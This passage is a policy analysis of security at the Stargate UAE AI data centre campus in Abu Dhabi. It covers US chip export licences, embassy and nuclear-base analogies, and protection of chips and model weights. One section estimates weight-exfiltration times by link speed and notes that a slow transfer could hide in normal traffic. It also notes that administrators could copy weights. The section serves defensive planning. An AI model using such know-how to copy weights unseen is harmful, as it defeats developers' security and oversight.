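The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Khazna, a G42 company, is developing it, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*), and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

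None of this capacity was known to be running in late 2026. On 18 November Epoch AI listed the site at zero megawatts and projected that two buildings would supply 200 megawatts in December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so it based the December estimate partly on progress at a similar data centre elsewhere in the Emirates. In October G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but gave no more specific date. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, more than twice what G42 expects.

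Epoch AI projects that the first phase will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. The Emirates will probably spread the other four gigawatts over several sites because of the war, but the first phase is going ahead at the original site. G42 told reporters that work was progressing as planned.

### The chip licences

The Biden administration licensed G42 to buy Nvidia chips in 2024. The Trump administration at first approved exports to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025). In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A gigawatt of computing capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes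 Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The first shipment had arrived by May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the Emirati government, G42, the related company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Every final recipient and user of the chips must be on the list. The rules on end use still apply. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that chips destined for a company headquartered in China would still need a licence.

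G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the department renews it. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington relaxed the controls significantly and that what it got in return is unclear. Critics of the deal can also point to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which reportedly found that G42 had provided Huawei, a Chinese company, with technology that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

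### What the public conditions cover

The November 2025 approval required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department has not published these requirements, although the Middle East Institute urged it to publish them and to include physical site security. The July rule contains no terms on guarding a site. Microsoft's president has said that his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" for its own chip approvals (Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*), but he did not give details.

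G42 has disclosed more about its own system, the Regulated Technology Environment. The US State Department described it in April 2026 as already operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 says the system includes physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation of regulated equipment. Semafor reports that G42 keeps its AI servers on different systems from the cameras and cooling, so that a hacker cannot use a weak camera to reach them. The company also bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres.

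American officials could check some of this remotely. G42 is developing a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to show where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. The department has not said whether American inspectors may enter the data halls, or how much notice they would have to give.

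These conditions deal mainly with chips or computing time reaching China. The published terms for Abu Dhabi contain much less about the host government and intruders, which are the main subjects of embassy rules.

### American operators elsewhere

The Abu Dhabi campus is unusually large, but American companies run data centres in many countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the total investment.

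The figures are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi deal, and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also counted a company as an operator even if it only provided cloud services in someone else's building.

Eighteen percent of 775 is about 140 projects, roughly half the number of US diplomatic facilities. Negotiating embassy-style terms for each would be a lot of work, and most of them probably do not hold anything valuable enough to justify it.

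Richardson and colleagues focus more on what Washington can do on its own. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The United States could therefore order OpenAI or Oracle to vet its staff in Abu Dhabi or to keep certain keys in the United States, but it could not order the Emirati police to stay out of the building. If G42, the landlord, became an American company, Washington would have the same authority over it, but the Emirates would still control the land and the police.

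### Outside the buildings

The most important part of the embassy arrangement is the host's duty to protect the embassy. No published agreement gives the Emirates such a duty towards the campus, and without an investment treaty the American companies can rely only on a basic duty of care under customary law. The Emirates still have good reasons to defend the site, because their own company is building it and their economic plans depend on it. The Straits Times reports that the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete.

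The two governments could still put the duty in a treaty. Washington would have some leverage, since the Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and the Emirates have agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Those investments restore some of the reciprocity that protects embassies.

No published rule requires Emirati authorities to get consent before entering the campus either. Such a rule could be agreed for part of the site, and it should cover clearly marked data halls. The UAE's national security adviser controls the company that owns the campus, so the person who gives consent should be an American, such as OpenAI's site manager or an official at the US embassy. Abu Dhabi may be open to the principle, since G42 already offers foreign governments "digital embassies". Firefighters would need an exception like the one in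 Estonia's treaty.

Outer guards are the easiest part of the embassy arrangement to copy, and G42 must already have some. Semafor describes G42's data centres as "physically locked down", but there is no public account of who guards the gates or what weapons they carry. If the ten-square-mile campus were square, its perimeter would be about 20 kilometres, and placing a guard every 200 metres would require 100 posts. Covering each post around the clock takes about five people, so the force would number about 500. The State Department's contractor in Kabul had 880 people on ordinary guard duty. Cameras and fence sensors would reduce the number needed in Abu Dhabi. The July rule helps a little, because it lets the eight American companies bring in security equipment such as thermal cameras without applying for a licence each time.

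### Inside the buildings

The campus has no known equivalent of an embassy's cleared rooms. G42 screens its workers, but no published condition requires any of them to be American or to hold a US security clearance.

Extending such a zone to a whole data hall would be very difficult. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, the first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips. Nvidia's standard GB300 cabinet holds 72, so the chips would fill roughly 1,400 cabinets. In a cluster that large, parts fail every day, and the technicians who replace them would need clearances. The United States struggled to find enough cleared workers for one office building in Moscow.

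The United States and the UAE could still agree on a small American zone. It might contain the equipment that stores encryption keys and the consoles administrators use to load models. OpenAI could do much of the administration from the United States and leave local technicians to replace failed parts under escort. G42's contractors have already built much of the first two buildings, but workers with security clearances could fit out the zone's rooms.

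Armed US personnel do not suit the campus as a whole. A company's guards would lack the immunity of embassy Marines and would be subject to Emirati firearms law. A smaller American presence has a precedent in Abu Dhabi. According to the UAE Embassy, US customs officers already conduct inspections and enforce American law at a facility there that screens passengers before they fly to the United States. A similar agreement could place a few officials at the campus to count chips or control a key room, but the two governments would have to decide whether those officials carried weapons.

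Emirati forces could do almost everything a large American force would do, and do it equally well. A large American force would also make it easier for Iran to argue that the campus was a military target.

OpenAI can secure its communications by encrypting everything it sends between Abu Dhabi and the United States, but it lacks an embassy's legal right to do so. The cables run through Emirati territory, and the authorities could interrupt them or order a telecoms company to help with surveillance. An agreement could copy Luxembourg's promise to the Red Cross not to interfere "by cyber means". OpenAI should also plan for the link being cut, since servers that need a key from the United States might be unable to restart.

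### Destroying and leaving

The campus has no published plan for emergency destruction. OpenAI could arrange to erase its weights without the host's help if its own staff controlled the keys.

Destroying the chips is impractical at a site of this size because there are about 100,000 of them. If G42 owns them, OpenAI also has no right to destroy them. The governments could instead require chips that stop working unless an American authority periodically renews their permission. The Emirates might not want to buy hardware that Washington could switch off, and Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches into its products.

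The campus also lacks the protection that an embassy keeps after its staff leave. If the Americans left, OpenAI could bring its people home and erase its weights, but G42 would keep the buildings and probably the chips. Letting G42's approval expire in April 2027 would stop new licence-free shipments but would not recover the chips already there.

The parties could agree on better terms for withdrawal. OpenAI would need a notice period and the right to erase its data before anyone else entered the halls. If the US government also wanted the chips back, it could negotiate an option to buy them at a set price. G42 would lose less under this option than in a seizure, but it would still give up scarce equipment during a crisis.

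### Copying 2 terabytes

All of this protects the weights from people who come to the building. Suppose instead that a thief has broken into the network and can send out the weights, which take up 2 terabytes, over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Two terabytes is 16,000 gigabits, so the copy takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The militants in Tehran needed roughly three hours to take the embassy, which is enough time for the thief to copy the weights six times.

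The size is plausible for a large model, since 2 trillion learned numbers at one byte each come to 2 terabytes. The speed of the link makes much more difference:

| Speed of the link | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.5 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours |
| 6 megabits per second | About 31 days |

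The last row is the most worrying. Six megabits per second is about what one high-definition video stream uses, so a patient thief could hide the transfer in a busy data centre's ordinary traffic. The guards at the gate wouldn't notice a network transfer, whether fast or slow. They might catch a technician carrying the weights out, though a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

A limit on outgoing traffic can delay a thief, as an embassy's walls and doors do. If the owner allows only 100 megabits per second out of the servers that hold the model, a thief needs almost two days to copy it, which gives monitoring software time to raise an alarm. The limit need not slow a model that answers in text, because 100 megabits per second is enough for about 2 million words every second, but images and video would need far more.

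Encryption does more than a traffic limit to protect the weights, because a thief who copies properly encrypted weights without the key cannot use them. The owner can keep the master key in the United States and release a working key only to servers verified to be running approved software. In an emergency, erasing the key makes every encrypted copy at the site unreadable within seconds.

Erasing the key does not help if a thief has already taken a readable copy of the weights, or an encrypted copy along with the key. The chips also need the weights in readable form to run the model. Recent Nvidia chips can keep the readable weights in a hardware enclave, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such systems. An administrator with permission to load or repair the model may be able to copy the weights without exploiting a flaw. The owner can give that permission to very few people, require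 two of them to act together, and log everything they do.

Guards are still worth having, because an attacker who can open a server and attach equipment to it has more ways to read its memory. But guards cannot stop someone who logs in from another country with a stolen password.

### Three assets with different needs

The campus needs the weights of released models on site to answer queries. Companies will run the same weights at many other sites, so extra security at one campus helps only if the others are not much weaker. A thief could let a rival offer the model cheaply or remove its safeguards, though the damage would shrink as better models appear. The main protections for these weights are encryption, a traffic limit and tight control over administrators. Host-country police and contract guards can protect the building.

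Theft of unreleased frontier weights would be more serious, because the thief would get a model that the developer's competitors do not yet have and that no one has finished testing. The most likely thief is a national intelligence service, possibly the host's own. No customers are using the model yet, so it does not need to be near them, and the best protection is to keep the weights in the United States. If a company had to use them abroad, it would need staff with security clearances, its own data hall, no connection to the public internet and a host that had agreed to stay out. Even then, the host's contractors may have tampered with the building, as happened at the Moscow embassy.

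The chips need the kind of protection that embassies provide well. Guards can check what leaves through the gate, officials can count the cabinets, and host forces can deal with intruders and drones. The owner, probably G42 at this campus, also needs protection from seizure. OpenAI's main risk is losing the use of the chips, so it needs a contract that covers interruptions and spare capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. Losing that capacity would be a large loss, but it could be replaced with money and time.

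### American bombs on allied bases

US nuclear weapons on allied air bases in Europe are a closer precedent than an embassy for guarding something very dangerous in a foreign country. At bases such as Kleine Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, a small US Air Force unit has custody of the bombs, which sit in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, and the host's forces guard the rest of the base. The bombs also have coded locks, so a thief could not easily set one off. An AI company could copy this division for a key room or a sealed store of weights, with Americans in control inside and Emirati forces outside. It would work much less well for a data hall, because a model, unlike a bomb in a vault, can be copied and is in use all day on a network. The arrangement also depends on troops, defence agreements and an alliance, which a company cannot supply itself. The host still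 controls the surroundings. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the authorities cut off outside electricity to Incirlik, a base widely believed to store American bombs, for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander.

### Whether to build there at all

The Middle East Institute argues for building in the Gulf. It expects the country with the most computing power to have the best AI, and it doubts that the United States can stay ahead of China by building only at home. Gulf sites would let American companies serve Asia and Africa, and they would tie the region to American chips and software. In return for chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China, and G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations. If Washington had refused to provide the chips, the Emirates would have had more reason to buy from China, though Chinese suppliers might have struggled to match the quality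 and quantity of Nvidia's chips.

Brookings warns that an expensive site, besides giving the host leverage, might commit the United States to defending it. It adds that no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety, because the host's enemies have not signed it. Even hardening and air defence may not protect the site from a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones.

These arguments mostly concern different assets, so they conflict less than they seem to. Serving customers in Asia requires chips and released weights. The risk of irreversible harm comes mainly from unreleased weights, and keeping those in the United States has little downside as long as American data centres have room for them.

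That condition may not last. Developers are short of chips and use a lot of inference for research, often with unreleased models. Brookings counts this research among the work that makes a foreign site most sensitive. A company with spare capacity in Abu Dhabi and work waiting for chips at home would be tempted to send its newest weights there, perhaps only for a few weeks.

US law does little to stop American companies from sending the weights of their most advanced models to the campus. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences, with some exemptions, to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Covington, the Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce that rule and has not yet replaced it. The July 2026 rule covers who may receive chips in the Emirates, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which models to run on them.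 Congress or the Commerce Department could require companies to keep unreleased frontier weights in the United States unless a site abroad met published security standards. This would not need the Emirates' agreement, because the duty would fall on American companies.
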